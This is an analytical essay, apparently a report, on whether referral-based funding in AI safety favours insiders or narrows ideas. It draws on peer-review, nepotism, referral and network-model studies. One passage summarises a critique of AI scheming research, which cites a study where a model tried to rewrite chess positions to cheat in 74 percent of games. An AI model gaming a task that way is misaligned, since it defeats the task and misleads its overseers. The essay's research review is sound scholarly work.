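*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how closeness of expertise affects evaluation. Boudreau and colleagues helped a US medical school run a grant competition for research on endocrine-related disease. The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as evaluators, from inside and outside the field. Each scored 15 proposals picked at random from 150. Evaluators and applicants didn't know one another's identities, and evaluators didn't know who else was scoring.

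Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, a large effect given that the standard deviation of the scores was 1.7 after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. If the school had relied only on the closest experts, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking.

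Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems. An outsider can find a proposal on hormone receptors plausible, while someone who has tried the same method knows why it usually fails. The researchers considered whether evaluators were marking down competitors or helping their own area, but the patterns in the scores didn't fit self-interest.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty helped a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. The experiment couldn't rule out that these proposals really were worse on average. Nobody observed the true quality of any proposal, so we can't say whether the specialists' harsher scores were more accurate, although Boudreau and colleagues argue that the closest experts' ranking was more meaningful.

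This seems to conflict with Li's result, since her reviewers were kinder to work near their own. One explanation is that her reviewers knew whose work it was. If specialists are harsh when they see only an idea but generous when they also see a name they have cited, their generosity is towards the person or the person's reputation. But the comparison doesn't settle this, because the studies differ in other ways. The NIH reviewers discussed applications as a group and were directing large sums towards or away from their own fields, while the medical school's evaluators scored short first-stage proposals alone.

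Expertise in an applicant's area can make an evaluator stricter. A trust network that sent every plan to a specialist who didn't know the applicant might approve fewer weak plans than an open call judged by generalists. That advantage would come from expertise, so a funder could get it without relying on friendship.

### Personal ties in Sweden and China

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) studied personal ties directly. In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council received 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Eleven committees assessed them, and five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on competence, relevance and method. The council refused to release the scores to Wennerås and Wold until a court ruled that they were public documents.

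Reviewers had to declare ties to applicants and took no part in scoring anyone they had a tie to. Withdrawing from a decision because of a personal or financial tie is called recusal. About one applicant in eight had a tie to someone on the committee.

Wennerås and Wold compared the competence scores with each applicant's publications, weighting every paper by its journal's impact factor, the average number of citations a paper in that journal receives in a year. Applicants with a tie scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex with equally good publications. An applicant without a tie would have needed 67 more impact points to make up the difference, or about three more papers in *Nature*. The average applicant had 40 points in total. The study is better known for finding that women needed 64 more impact points than men to get the same score.

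Recusal did not remove the advantage, since all of it came from reviewers with no declared tie to the applicant. Wennerås and Wold attribute it to these reviewers raising their scores for people connected to a fellow committee member. The members will serve together again, and each may have a former student applying in a later round. Recusal addresses one member's bias, but not the goodwill the rest of the committee has towards that member.

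The sample is small, with only about 14 applicants who had a tie, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the bonus runs from 29 to 105 impact points. Merit is also measured by past output, which makes it hard to tell information from favouritism. Applicants with ties had better publication records on average, and Wennerås and Wold object only to the bonus they received beyond what those records earned. But an evaluator with real private information would also give scores that differ from what the publication list predicts. If the applicants with ties later did better work than their 1995 records suggested, the bonus was partly deserved, but Wennerås and Wold had no later results to check this.

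Sandstrom (2011) explains that studies like this are rare because data on conflicts of interest are hard to get. One of the few he lists is the replication that he and Hällsten published in 2008, which used the same definition of a tie for new applications to the Swedish council and made better allowance for differences between committees and between fields. Women now had an advantage of about 10 percent over men, but applicants of either sex who had a tie to a reviewer still scored about 15 percent higher. Because the finding about connections held even though the finding about sex reversed, it is much harder to dismiss the earlier result as an accident of 14 people. The replication still compared scores with past publications, so it doesn't resolve the question of private information either.

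*Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2018) studied elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering. In China, people from the same home town often do each other favours, but the tie carries little information about their research. Candidates who shared a home town with a member of the selection committee were 39 percent more likely to be elected. The whole advantage arose when the committee met in person. Among those elected, candidates with a home-town tie were half as likely as the others to have a high-impact publication.

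This matches the favouritism column of the table. The connected winners were weaker on average, and there is no obvious reason for candidates from committee members' home towns to have been weaker than the others. High-impact publications are an incomplete measure of merit, especially for engineers, but a committee member is unlikely to know that a candidate's work is better than it looks merely because the two grew up in the same city. The result applies less directly to former colleagues, who may do a candidate a favour but also know a great deal about the candidate's work.

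### The "old boys" charge against the NSF

In 1975 John Conlan, a Republican congressman from Arizona, told a House subcommittee that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran an "old boys" system. He said its programme managers asked trusted friends to review proposals, and that these friends suggested their own friends as reviewers. Conlan wasn't neutral, since he was also campaigning against a school course the NSF had paid for. But his description is close to what critics now say about AI safety funding, and it led to one of the few experiments on the subject.

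Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, took 150 NSF proposals, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had already funded half and rejected half. New reviewers, not chosen by NSF staff, then assessed all 150. If programme managers had been picking reviewers who would favour their friends, the new reviewers should have judged the proposals systematically differently.

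Cole, Cole and Simon found no evidence of such a bias in the choice of reviewers, but they did find a great deal of disagreement. The new reviews would have reversed roughly 25 to 30 percent of the decisions. Since the NSF had funded half the proposals, tossing a coin would have reversed 50 percent, so the outcome was about halfway between perfect agreement and chance. Boudreau and colleagues, citing the experiment, note that reviewers sometimes differed more from one another than the proposals did.

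This clears the NSF of the charge that its staff chose friendly reviewers. It doesn't show that the system was open, because the new reviewers were also established scientists and may have shared the first group's assumptions about which people and topics deserved money. Comparing two groups from the same discipline would not reveal a prejudice that everyone in that discipline holds.

The disagreement also limits what anyone can learn from a single case. The twice-rejected applicant in the 2022 dispute may just have drawn the wrong assessors. A well-connected applicant who gets a grant for a weak-looking plan may likewise just have been lucky with theirs. With this much chance involved, favouritism can be detected only by averaging over many decisions.

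### Venture capital

Start-up investors are a useful comparison because they back young people with short records and eventually find out whether they were right. The test is whether the start-up reaches a stock market listing or a good sale.

*The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) found that venture capitalists preferred to invest with partners who shared their ethnic background, education or former employer. This is an example of homophily, the tendency to know and recommend people like oneself. Investments by similar partners were less likely to succeed, especially in early-stage start-ups.

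Hegde and Tumlinson (2014) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Does Social Proximity Enhance Business Partnerships?* US venture capitalists were more likely to invest in start-ups whose executives shared their ethnic background, particularly when the start-up's prospects looked poor. These investments did better, judged by stock market listings and the companies' income afterwards.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they examine different relationships. Gompers and his co-authors studied ties between investors, while Hegde and Tumlinson studied ties between investors and the people who ran the companies. Both results could hold in the same deal, since two similar investors may fail to challenge each other, while an investor and a founder with a common background may find it easier to work together.

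Neither study gives much support to the idea that acquaintances are easier to judge. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan think the damage came mostly from poor decisions after the investment. Hegde and Tumlinson attribute most of the benefit to better communication and coordination after the investment, rather than better choice of companies. Most grantmakers are far less involved in a project after funding it than investors are. Where they do stay involved, as in active grantmaking, a good relationship with the founder could help, and evaluators who are too much alike could hurt. A shared background is also only a rough sign of a personal tie, since most people who went to the same university have never met.

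### What carries over to a field with few clear results

None of the science funding studies tests the claim that Ana's former colleague knows things about her that an application would not reveal. The NIH kept such people out of the decision. The Swedish studies included personal ties but had no data on later results. Sharing a home town does not mean two people have worked together. The best evidence for the claim is still the Kolkata experiment on referrals, which used puzzles rather than research.

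The studies support treating expertise and friendship as separate. In AI safety they often come together, but a funder can partly separate them by asking Ana's former colleague for facts about how she works and asking a specialist who has never met her to judge the plan. Li's results suggest that a specialist's closeness to the subject is worth having even if it brings some bias, and those of Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a specialist who doesn't know the applicant may be the strictest reader.

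The Swedish finding applies to AI safety more readily than most because it requires only that evaluators care what their colleagues think, not that anyone has a good measure of success. Evaluators in AI safety serve together on several funds, so we have at least as much reason to expect this kind of goodwill there as in the Swedish case. We don't know how large the effect would be.

Li's method would be hard to repeat in AI safety. She measured quality by citations, and in a small field many citations come from the same people who recommend and approve the grants. A researcher they like will tend to get both the money and the citations, so favouritism will look like good judgement. Li dealt with this problem at the NIH by comparing permanent with temporary committee members. That comparison is impossible at a fund with six evaluators who all know the applicant.

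Sample size is also a problem. Suppose a fund has received 4,000 applications, half of them from people its evaluators know, and has approved about a fifth of the total. Chance alone could easily move the difference between the two groups' success rates by 2.5 percentage points in either direction, five times the bias Li found. The fund could detect a ten-point gap, like the one in the table at the start of this section, but it would still have to work out what caused it.

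A funder could use the design of Cole, Cole and Simon without citation data or thousands of applications. It could take 100 past applications, half of them successful, remove the names and any sign of the decision, and pay competent people outside its network to assess them. If the outsiders rated the funded strangers as highly as the fund did, but rated the funded acquaintances much lower than the fund did, the fund would have to explain the difference. Its evaluators might have had private information about the acquaintances, so it would help if they had recorded at the time what they knew about each person. The outsiders would also disagree with each other, probably by a lot, so the fund would need several assessments of each application to tell a real difference from noise.

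## Can funding by referral narrow the ideas that get money?

Even if every evaluator is honest, a field funded through referrals could end up supporting fewer kinds of research than it should, because grantees help choose later grantees. When a researcher does well with a grant, grantmakers start asking for her opinion. A few years later she may referee proposals, advise a donor or have her own grant budget. She recommends people she knows, many of whom learned the subject where she did and think the same problems matter. Some of them get grants and then recommend others.

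People in AI safety move easily between these roles. Transformer reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. These moves make the loop possible, but whether it narrows the field's ideas depends on how people make referrals and how evaluators choose.

### A loop between two schools

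Suppose a field has two equally good schools of thought, A and B, with the same number of candidates looking for money. Because A's founders arrived first, 70 percent of the people whose recommendations count belong to A. Members of both schools give 80 percent of their referrals to their own school. The evaluators don't care which school a candidate comes from.

If *x* is A's share of the recommenders, its share of the people they refer is

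*r* = 0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.2 + 0.6*x*

When *x* is 70 percent, *r* is 62 percent. If the successful candidates become the next recommenders, A's share falls to 62 percent, then 57, then 54, and continues towards 50. A's majority shrinks because A is larger than B, so the fifth of A's referrals that go to B outnumber the referrals A gets from B.

Now suppose the evaluators accept A's candidates twice as often as B's, say 40 percent of them against 20 percent. A's share of the next group of recommenders becomes

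*x*′ = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

A's share rises from 70 percent to 77, then 79, and settles near 82. If people referred candidates without regard to school, *r* would always be one half, and the same evaluators would give A 67 percent. Homophily therefore amplifies the evaluators' bias, but it does not create a lasting majority when the evaluators are neutral.

| Share of referrals that go to one's own school | A's eventual share, neutral evaluators | A's eventual share, evaluators who accept A twice as often |
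|---|---|---|
| 50% (neutral referrals) | 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |

The reassuring middle column needs two qualifications. First, the return to 50 percent can take a long time, and a young field may make its most important choices in the meantime. With 80 percent of referrals staying within each school, each round removes two-fifths of the remaining gap, and a round lasts as long as it takes a grantee to become a recommender. If that is five years, school A still has 57 percent after a decade, or 66 percent if 95 percent of referrals stay within each school.

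Both schools must also be equally inclined to refer their own members. If A's members gave 80 percent of their referrals to A but B's members gave only 60 percent to B, A's share would settle at two-thirds even if evaluators were neutral. This could happen if B's members wanted to seem fair, or if A's members were better known.

### Whom referrals leave out

The Malawi recruitment drive had this kind of imbalance, since men referred few women although they knew qualified ones. In 2011 Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, put up fliers in the country's two main cities to recruit survey interviewers. It assessed 816 applicants and asked each to refer a friend or relative. Beaman and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, a woman, or anyone they liked. As in the Kolkata experiment, some applicants got a fixed fee and others got a smaller fee plus a bonus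 if the person they referred qualified.

When applicants could refer anyone, 30 percent of the people they referred were women, compared with 38 percent of the applicants who had answered the fliers. The gap came from male applicants, who referred men 77 percent of the time. Women referred women 43 percent of the time, close to women's share of the applicants.

Men who had to refer a woman brought someone 84 percent of the time, the same rate as men who had to refer a man, and the women they brought were about as likely to qualify. The bonus did not lead men with a free choice to refer more women. Women made up 23 percent of their referrals under the fixed fees and 21 percent with the bonus.

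Among men who had to refer a man, the bonus raised the chance that the person referred would qualify by about 20 percentage points. There was no such improvement among men who had to refer a woman. The men may have been better at judging other men's ability, or persuading the best women to apply may have taken more effort than the bonus was worth. If the first explanation is right, a recommender from school A may be able to name a good researcher from school B but be less able to pick the best one there than in their own school.

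If the people referred in Malawi had gone on to refer others in the same way, women's share would have settled where

*w* = 0.43*w* + 0.23(1 − *w*)

which gives about 29 percent. Nearly all of the fall from 38 percent happens in the first round, and it doesn't require anyone to turn down a qualified woman. The experiment had only one round, so this is an extrapolation.

The recommenders were applicants themselves rather than established staff, so they may have avoided naming strong competitors. Beaman and colleagues tested for this by making the competition more obvious to some applicants. They found no sign that doing so lowered the quality of referrals, though their estimates were imprecise.

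The experiment's findings about gender may also not apply to schools of thought. A man who overlooks a qualified woman may have no objection to her, whereas a researcher who overlooks a rival may sincerely think the rival's work is a waste of money. People could therefore favor their own side more strongly where ideas are concerned, but the experiment can't show whether they do. Research funders might find overlooked candidates by asking referrers, "Who is the best person working on an approach you think is wrong?"

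### Does a field need people who hear less from each other?

A field with fewer approaches isn't necessarily worse, since research is supposed to eliminate bad ideas. Philosophers of science have used simple computer models to study when a group also gives up good ones.

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, took his model from two economists. In rough outline, ten doctors have an old treatment that they know cures half their patients. They also have a new one that cures 51 percent, but they know only that it may be slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. Each doctor uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if all ten doctors go back to the old treatment, the group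 stays wrong permanently.

With these numbers, a doctor who gives the new treatment to 100 patients has about a 38 percent chance of curing fewer than 50. If all the doctors see all the results, a few unlucky early results can lead everyone to stop testing the treatment at once. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours, those results discourage a few doctors while the rest keep testing, and their later results can eventually correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections could be more reliable, but they took longer to agree.

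Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that stubbornness can have a similar effect, because scientists who start with extreme beliefs don't abandon a hypothesis after one bad result. His example is research on stomach ulcers. A large 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. But when scientists are stubborn and also hear little from each other, the group never agrees. Zollman therefore recommends diversity that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

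Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the numbers in these models and found that the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. It appears mainly in hard problems, where there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the two options are nearly equally good. If each doctor in the example treated 10,000 patients instead of 100, the chance of a misleading result would fall from 38 percent to about 2 percent, so isolation would protect the group from little. Rosenstock and her co-authors conclude that telling real scientists to communicate less would be bad advice.

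A young field may well meet the special conditions, since it has few researchers and its early results are often ambiguous. But nobody has estimated the model's parameters for AI safety. The model also leaves out funders, so researchers in it can keep testing an unpopular idea for as long as they believe in it. In a field with one dominant funder, a misleading result that convinces only that funder can end a line of work, even if the researchers barely talk to each other.

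A funder can also protect a promising idea without restricting what researchers share, by paying a few competent people to pursue an approach that most evaluators have given up on and setting a date to review the results. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* supports considering options other than limiting communication, because it treats sparse networks as only one of several ways to preserve different solutions while a group decides. Modellers have not settled how much temporary diversity matters, and *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* examines whether it is the decisive factor. A small reserve for unpopular approaches is a reasonable precaution, but a funder can't use the models to determine how large it should be.

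### Why insiders did well in one funding round

In 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the people who recommended grants in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round worth $9.6 million. He is not an effective altruist, and SFF has no formal connection to the movement. Yet by his count, most of the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding in the titles of their applications. He praised the other recommenders' effort and good faith, and thought insiders had three advantages:

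- They knew that the fund existed and what would improve their chances.
- The recommenders knew them, or trusted someone who did. Nobody had time to look properly at every reasonable organisation, so the recommenders fell back on impressions they already had.
- An EA label made the recommenders comfortable. It suggested that an applicant would keep to accepted causes and avoid doing anything alarming.

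In the example of the two schools, knowing about the fund would increase A's share of the candidates, and evaluators' familiarity and comfort with A's candidates would increase those candidates' acceptance rate. Some of that increase may reflect real knowledge of the applicants.

Mowshowitz also thought the round had too much money for the number of good projects the recommenders knew about, and that any one recommender, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Applicants mostly had to clear a threshold rather than beat each other, so insiders were not taking money from better outsiders. An unfamiliar project could still miss out because nobody had found out whether it was good, and more time for vetting would have helped. When a fund has more good proposals than money, however, each grant to a familiar applicant leaves less for others.

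He thought the process affected ideas as well as people. Applicants did better if they could explain their impact in a standard way, such as by promising policy papers on AI risk. The need to look competent favoured projects with concrete successes over ambitious ones that would probably fail but might be worth far more. This is one recommender's account of one round, and he was open about his deep disagreements with effective altruism. He described his experience of the decisions but did not compare successful and unsuccessful applications. His explanation is still credible because he took part in the decisions and did not attribute these effects to bad faith.

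### Learning what the field considers important

Newcomers also pick up a field's ideas long before they apply for money. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that the AI safety community maintains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together, members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas continue to influence how people elsewhere think about AI.

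A stranger can read the forums or enter a competition without an introduction, but by the time she applies for a grant, she has learned which problems the community thinks are important and how its members argue about them. A funder that checked only whether strangers got grants would not notice if those strangers all had the same ideas.

Ahmed and her colleagues describe this process in detail but do not measure it. They also chose not to examine in depth the rival community of researchers working on AI's present-day harms. Every discipline teaches its students what counts as a good question, and without a comparison we can't say whether AI safety does so more strongly than other fields of its age.

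### Who sits on the grantmaking teams?

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, made a more specific accusation in a series of forum posts. He argued that AI governance needed political advocates far more than it needed further research, and that funders kept paying for research because they were mostly researchers themselves. His group had closed after the main funders turned it down, so he had an obvious interest in the question, which he did not hide.

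He examined the public biographies of grantmaking staff at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each person with a little experience as 15 percent of one, for a total of five advocates. By a similar method he counted 19 researchers, almost four for every advocate. He had also estimated that three researchers worked on US AI governance for every advocate.

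The ratio depends on his weights. It would be about two and a half to one if each borderline case counted as a full advocate, and 15 to one if only the clear cases counted. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, so his general point about the staff holds, but "four to one" is much less exact than it sounds.

It is hard to tell whether the staff's backgrounds caused the pattern of grants. People find work like their own easier to understand, so staff with research backgrounds could accept research proposals more often without realising it. But a funder that had already decided research was more valuable would also hire people who could judge it. In that case, the funder's priorities would explain both the hiring and the grants.

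Open Philanthropy gave several other reasons in its rejection letter: the scarcity of money for advocacy groups of this legal type, due to the less favourable tax treatment of donations to them; the strength of other advocacy organisations; and doubts about this group's lobbying record. A biased grantmaker could sincerely give the same reasons as an unbiased one. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. If the share of their grants that goes to advocacy then rises while the quality of proposals stays the same, his explanation will look stronger.

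### Interpretability and the ape-language comparison

Critics have also accused the field of crowding into particular research topics, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers by studying its internal parts. In Transformer's article on insularity, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes it to the views of the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and of grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods.

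The two complaints require different evidence. A topic can become crowded just because it has money. In 2024, the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a partly economic explanation for the popularity of interpretability research: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A student who has never met a grantmaker can see which topics have fellowships and choose one of them. An open call for interpretability research, judged entirely by strangers, would attract her just as well, so the crowding is weak evidence against referrals in particular.

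Reinventing methods is closer to what critics mean by insularity, because the waste comes from not reading outsiders' work, but nobody in the article estimates how often it happens. Transformer also notes that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work. At least one large employer in the field can apparently reduce its investment in a fashionable topic, although a company's research managers face different pressures than a grantmaker does. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

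In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) make a more detailed criticism of research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Those attempts began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, when she first saw a swan, signed "water bird". But the researchers, some of whom raised the animals like children, interpreted the signs generously and wrote down the most impressive ones. They did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

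Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, the field lost its funding.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. For example, one study reported that AI models cheat at chess. One model tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 percent of games, and they accept this as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as cheating,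 and these may just have been bad moves.

They also suggest a social cause. A small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers and had already argued that extremely capable AI could arrive soon. Summerfield and colleagues therefore see a constant risk of groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had been formally peer reviewed.

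Summerfield and colleagues make a better case for the weaknesses than for this cause. They did not compare the papers with similar work by researchers outside the community, who may make the same mistakes. The lack of peer review is especially weak evidence, since researchers throughout machine learning now publish papers before review. They also did not examine who paid for the studies or how the researchers got their grants.

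The ape research is also an imperfect precedent for the effects of a trust network. Its errors came largely from attachment to the animals, the prospect of fame and poor methods, all of which can occur without researchers funding their friends. Terrace was himself an enthusiast, so the correction came from inside the field once someone collected the right data. The case shows how a group can persuade itself with weak evidence, but we can learn little from it about whether funding by referral makes this more likely.

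Summerfield and colleagues judged the evidence available in July 2025 and left open the possibility that AI systems can scheme. They praise the field's high standards for sharing data and code, and they want more rigorous studies because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

### Other reasons a field might look narrow

People may share a view because they have seen the same evidence. Most vaccine researchers think vaccines work, for example, and this doesn't suggest favoritism in funding. People who think advanced AI is dangerous are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so some agreement in the field is inevitable. The example of the two schools assumed that A and B were equally good. If A's research is better, evaluators may be right to accept its candidates more often, and referrals among A's members will help that research spread.

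The history of AI safety partly supports this reply. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed work on alignment, the problem of making AI act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe". If donors had relied on ordinary academic opinion, they would probably have funded much less of it. A close group kept pursuing a hypothesis that most academics had rejected, much as the isolated doctors do in Zollman's model. An insular field can therefore increase the variety of ideas in science as a whole while reducing the variety within itself.

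This is a good argument for letting such a group form in the first place. It is a weaker argument for how the group now chooses between competing approaches, because academic departments no longer ignore the subject. The group could also be wrong about which research will help, even if it was right that AI is dangerous.

Defenders can also point out that funders support people who disagree with each other. SFF asked Mowshowitz for recommendations even though he objected to much of what effective altruism does. In his round, none of the recommenders would have spent all the money alone, but their combined choices used almost all of it, so they evidently did not all like the same projects.

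Variety is hard to judge without an agreed list of alternatives. A set of grants for interpretability, model testing and policy research looks broad to someone who accepts the field's basic assumptions, but narrow to someone who thinks political campaigning or present-day harms should come first. A funder can also support people who disagree strongly on one question but all agree on another.

Money alone could also explain much of the pattern. Suppose one funder controls 75 percent of a field's money, roughly Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money in 2025, and gives 80 percent of its grants to school A. All the other funders together divide their money equally between A and B. A then receives

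0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 72.5 percent

of the total, even if nobody has used a referral. If the large funder chose all its grants through anonymous open calls but kept the same priorities, A's share would not change. Critics who want a wider range of ideas may therefore gain more from additional independent donors than from a different application process.

### What grant records could show

A funder could separate some of these explanations by tracking each school's share at each stage of the funding process. In the example where A settles at 82 percent of the successful candidates, it has 50 percent of the candidates in the field and 69 percent of the referrals. The rise from 50 to 69 percent comes from whom people refer, and the rise from 69 to 82 percent comes from whom the evaluators accept. Someone who saw only the list of grants would know the 82 percent but not how much each stage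 contributed to it.

| Possible explanation | What the records would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| People refer their own school | A's share is higher among referred candidates than among strangers who apply |
| Evaluators favour their own school | Evaluators from A score A's proposals higher than evaluators from B do, and the reverse |
| Evaluators share good evidence | Evaluators from both schools, and qualified outsiders, prefer the same proposals, which later produce better results |
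| The main funder's priorities decide | Its open calls and its referrals lead to a similar mix of grants, and the field's mix changes when other donors arrive |

Several of these can be true at once, so a funder should measure each stage separately. The most useful test would adapt the NSF experiment by having evaluators from different schools score the same anonymous proposals before they talk to each other. If they all preferred A's proposals, that would be evidence against evaluators simply favouring their own side. The funder would still need outside evaluators and a later measure of results, in case everyone had learned the same prejudice from the same forums and courses.

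Public lists of grants can't support these tests, because they leave out rejected applicants and rarely record who recommended the successful ones. A funder's private records are better but still omit people who never applied. Estimating how many good candidates each school has would require a survey of researchers in the field and in neighbouring ones.

Someone would also have to sort the proposals into schools, preferably without knowing which had succeeded. That would be fairly easy for interpretability or political advocacy, but much harder for an approach that has no name yet. Funding by referral may be most likely to miss such an approach, because the approach has no established members to recommend it.

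## Does a close network make disagreement more costly?

A researcher inside the network who thinks a colleague's results are wrong, or that a funder is wasting money, risks losing friends, grants and job prospects by saying so. A field can therefore miss an idea because someone inside the network decides to keep quiet, as well as because nobody refers the person who has it.

These losses come from different people. A funder can promise not to hold criticism against an applicant, but it can't stop her friends from resenting what she wrote about them, and it has little influence over an employer who asks around about her before deciding whether to hire her.

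Even a small risk can keep people quiet. Suppose Ana gets her $60,000 and then finds a flaw in a method invented by a well-liked researcher. If she thinks publishing it carries a 5 percent chance of losing a second grant of the same size, speaking up has an expected cost to her of $3,000. The benefit goes mostly to others who would have used the method, so she may stay silent even if the correction is worth far more than $3,000 to the field. Because she acts on the risk she perceives, this would be true even if her estimate were wrong.

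### Why it matters that funders know each other

A hypothetical critic has three funders, any one of which could keep her work going. Each has a 10 percent chance of dropping her if she publishes her criticism. The chance that all three drop her is 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they decide independently, but 10 percent if they discuss her and form a shared opinion.

| | Funders decide independently | They share one opinion half the time | They always share one opinion |
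|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one funder | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all three | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| Average number of funders lost | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Funders who share an opinion are no harsher on average. A critic who needed all three grants to survive would even be safer if her funders agreed. But if she can manage with one funder, shared opinions make her far more likely to lose all her funding, and even occasional agreement removes most of the protection that three funders would otherwise give her.

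In a denser network, a critic and the person she criticises also have more mutual acquaintances who may be caught between them. In a field of 20 people where half of all possible ties exist at random, the two have an average of 18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5 acquaintances in common. If only a tenth of the ties exist, the average is 18 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.18, so cutting density to a fifth cuts the number of mutual acquaintances to a twenty-fifth.

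Dependence on one dominant funder is a separate danger, because that funder can end most careers in a field by itself. Adding more funders would reduce that danger, but several funders protect critics only if each forms its own opinions.

Close networks also make some disagreement easier. A researcher can tell a friend over lunch that his method is flawed, and he may fix it without anyone losing face. Someone who knows her can also assure a funder that she meant well. But these advantages go to people already in the network, and a private correction doesn't help a stranger who is using the same method.

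### What happened when leading scientists died

The most informative large study of how a dominant figure affects other researchers is a biomedical one, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin started with 12,935 elite life scientists and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death among these 452 was 61.

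The researchers used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to find the narrow subfields in which each star had recently worked. They compared these with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. For example, if outsiders' papers rose by 10 percent after a star's death and by 2 percent over the same years in the matched subfields, the researchers would attribute roughly 8 percentage points of the increase to the death.

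After a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more on average, and after five years their increase was large enough to offset the collaborators' decline. NIH grants to these non-collaborators rose by about 12 percent. Their increase in papers was largest among the most cited. The number that ended up in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not clearly change. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield and worked on its central questions using ideas from elsewhere.

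Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and only another three had edited a journal, so few could have used those positions to block outsiders' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge such eminent scientists. Consistent with this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13 percent in the subfields of the more highly cited half of the stars, compared with a statistically unclear 4 percent for the rest.

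They also tested whether close-knit subfields were harder to enter. They measured "cliquishness" by how often two scientists who had both written papers with a third had also written with each other. This is related to network density but different from it. Among the subfields of the most-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 percent in the less cliquish half and 7 percent in the more cliquish half. Critics of trust networks would expect a gap in this direction, but one of this size could easily arise by chance.

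Another comparison grouped subfields by how many of the collaborators the star left behind had served on NIH funding panels. Outsiders' papers rose by about 14 percent where few had served, but there was no sign of a rise where more had, although this second group was small and the estimate imprecise. Neither comparison can show cause, since close-knit subfields may differ from others in ways unrelated to their social ties.

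The study also measures entry into a subfield, which is different from criticism. An outsider may stay away because she expects the star to reach the best results first, not because she fears punishment. The newcomers mostly added to existing work rather than overturning it, and their total output did not rise because they moved effort from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues caution that gatekeeping may help a field in its early days by letting people build on shared assumptions and methods.

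Still, the result weakens a common defence of close networks, that nobody in power is punishing anyone, because a prominent person can deter people without ever having blocked them. And in AI safety, some of the people who shape the research agenda also evaluate grants, which these stars almost never did.

### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

The best-known testimony about fear of funders in effective altruism concerns a paper about the study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They criticised its leading approach, which they called "techno-utopian", for mixing moral values into what looked like neutral analysis of risk.

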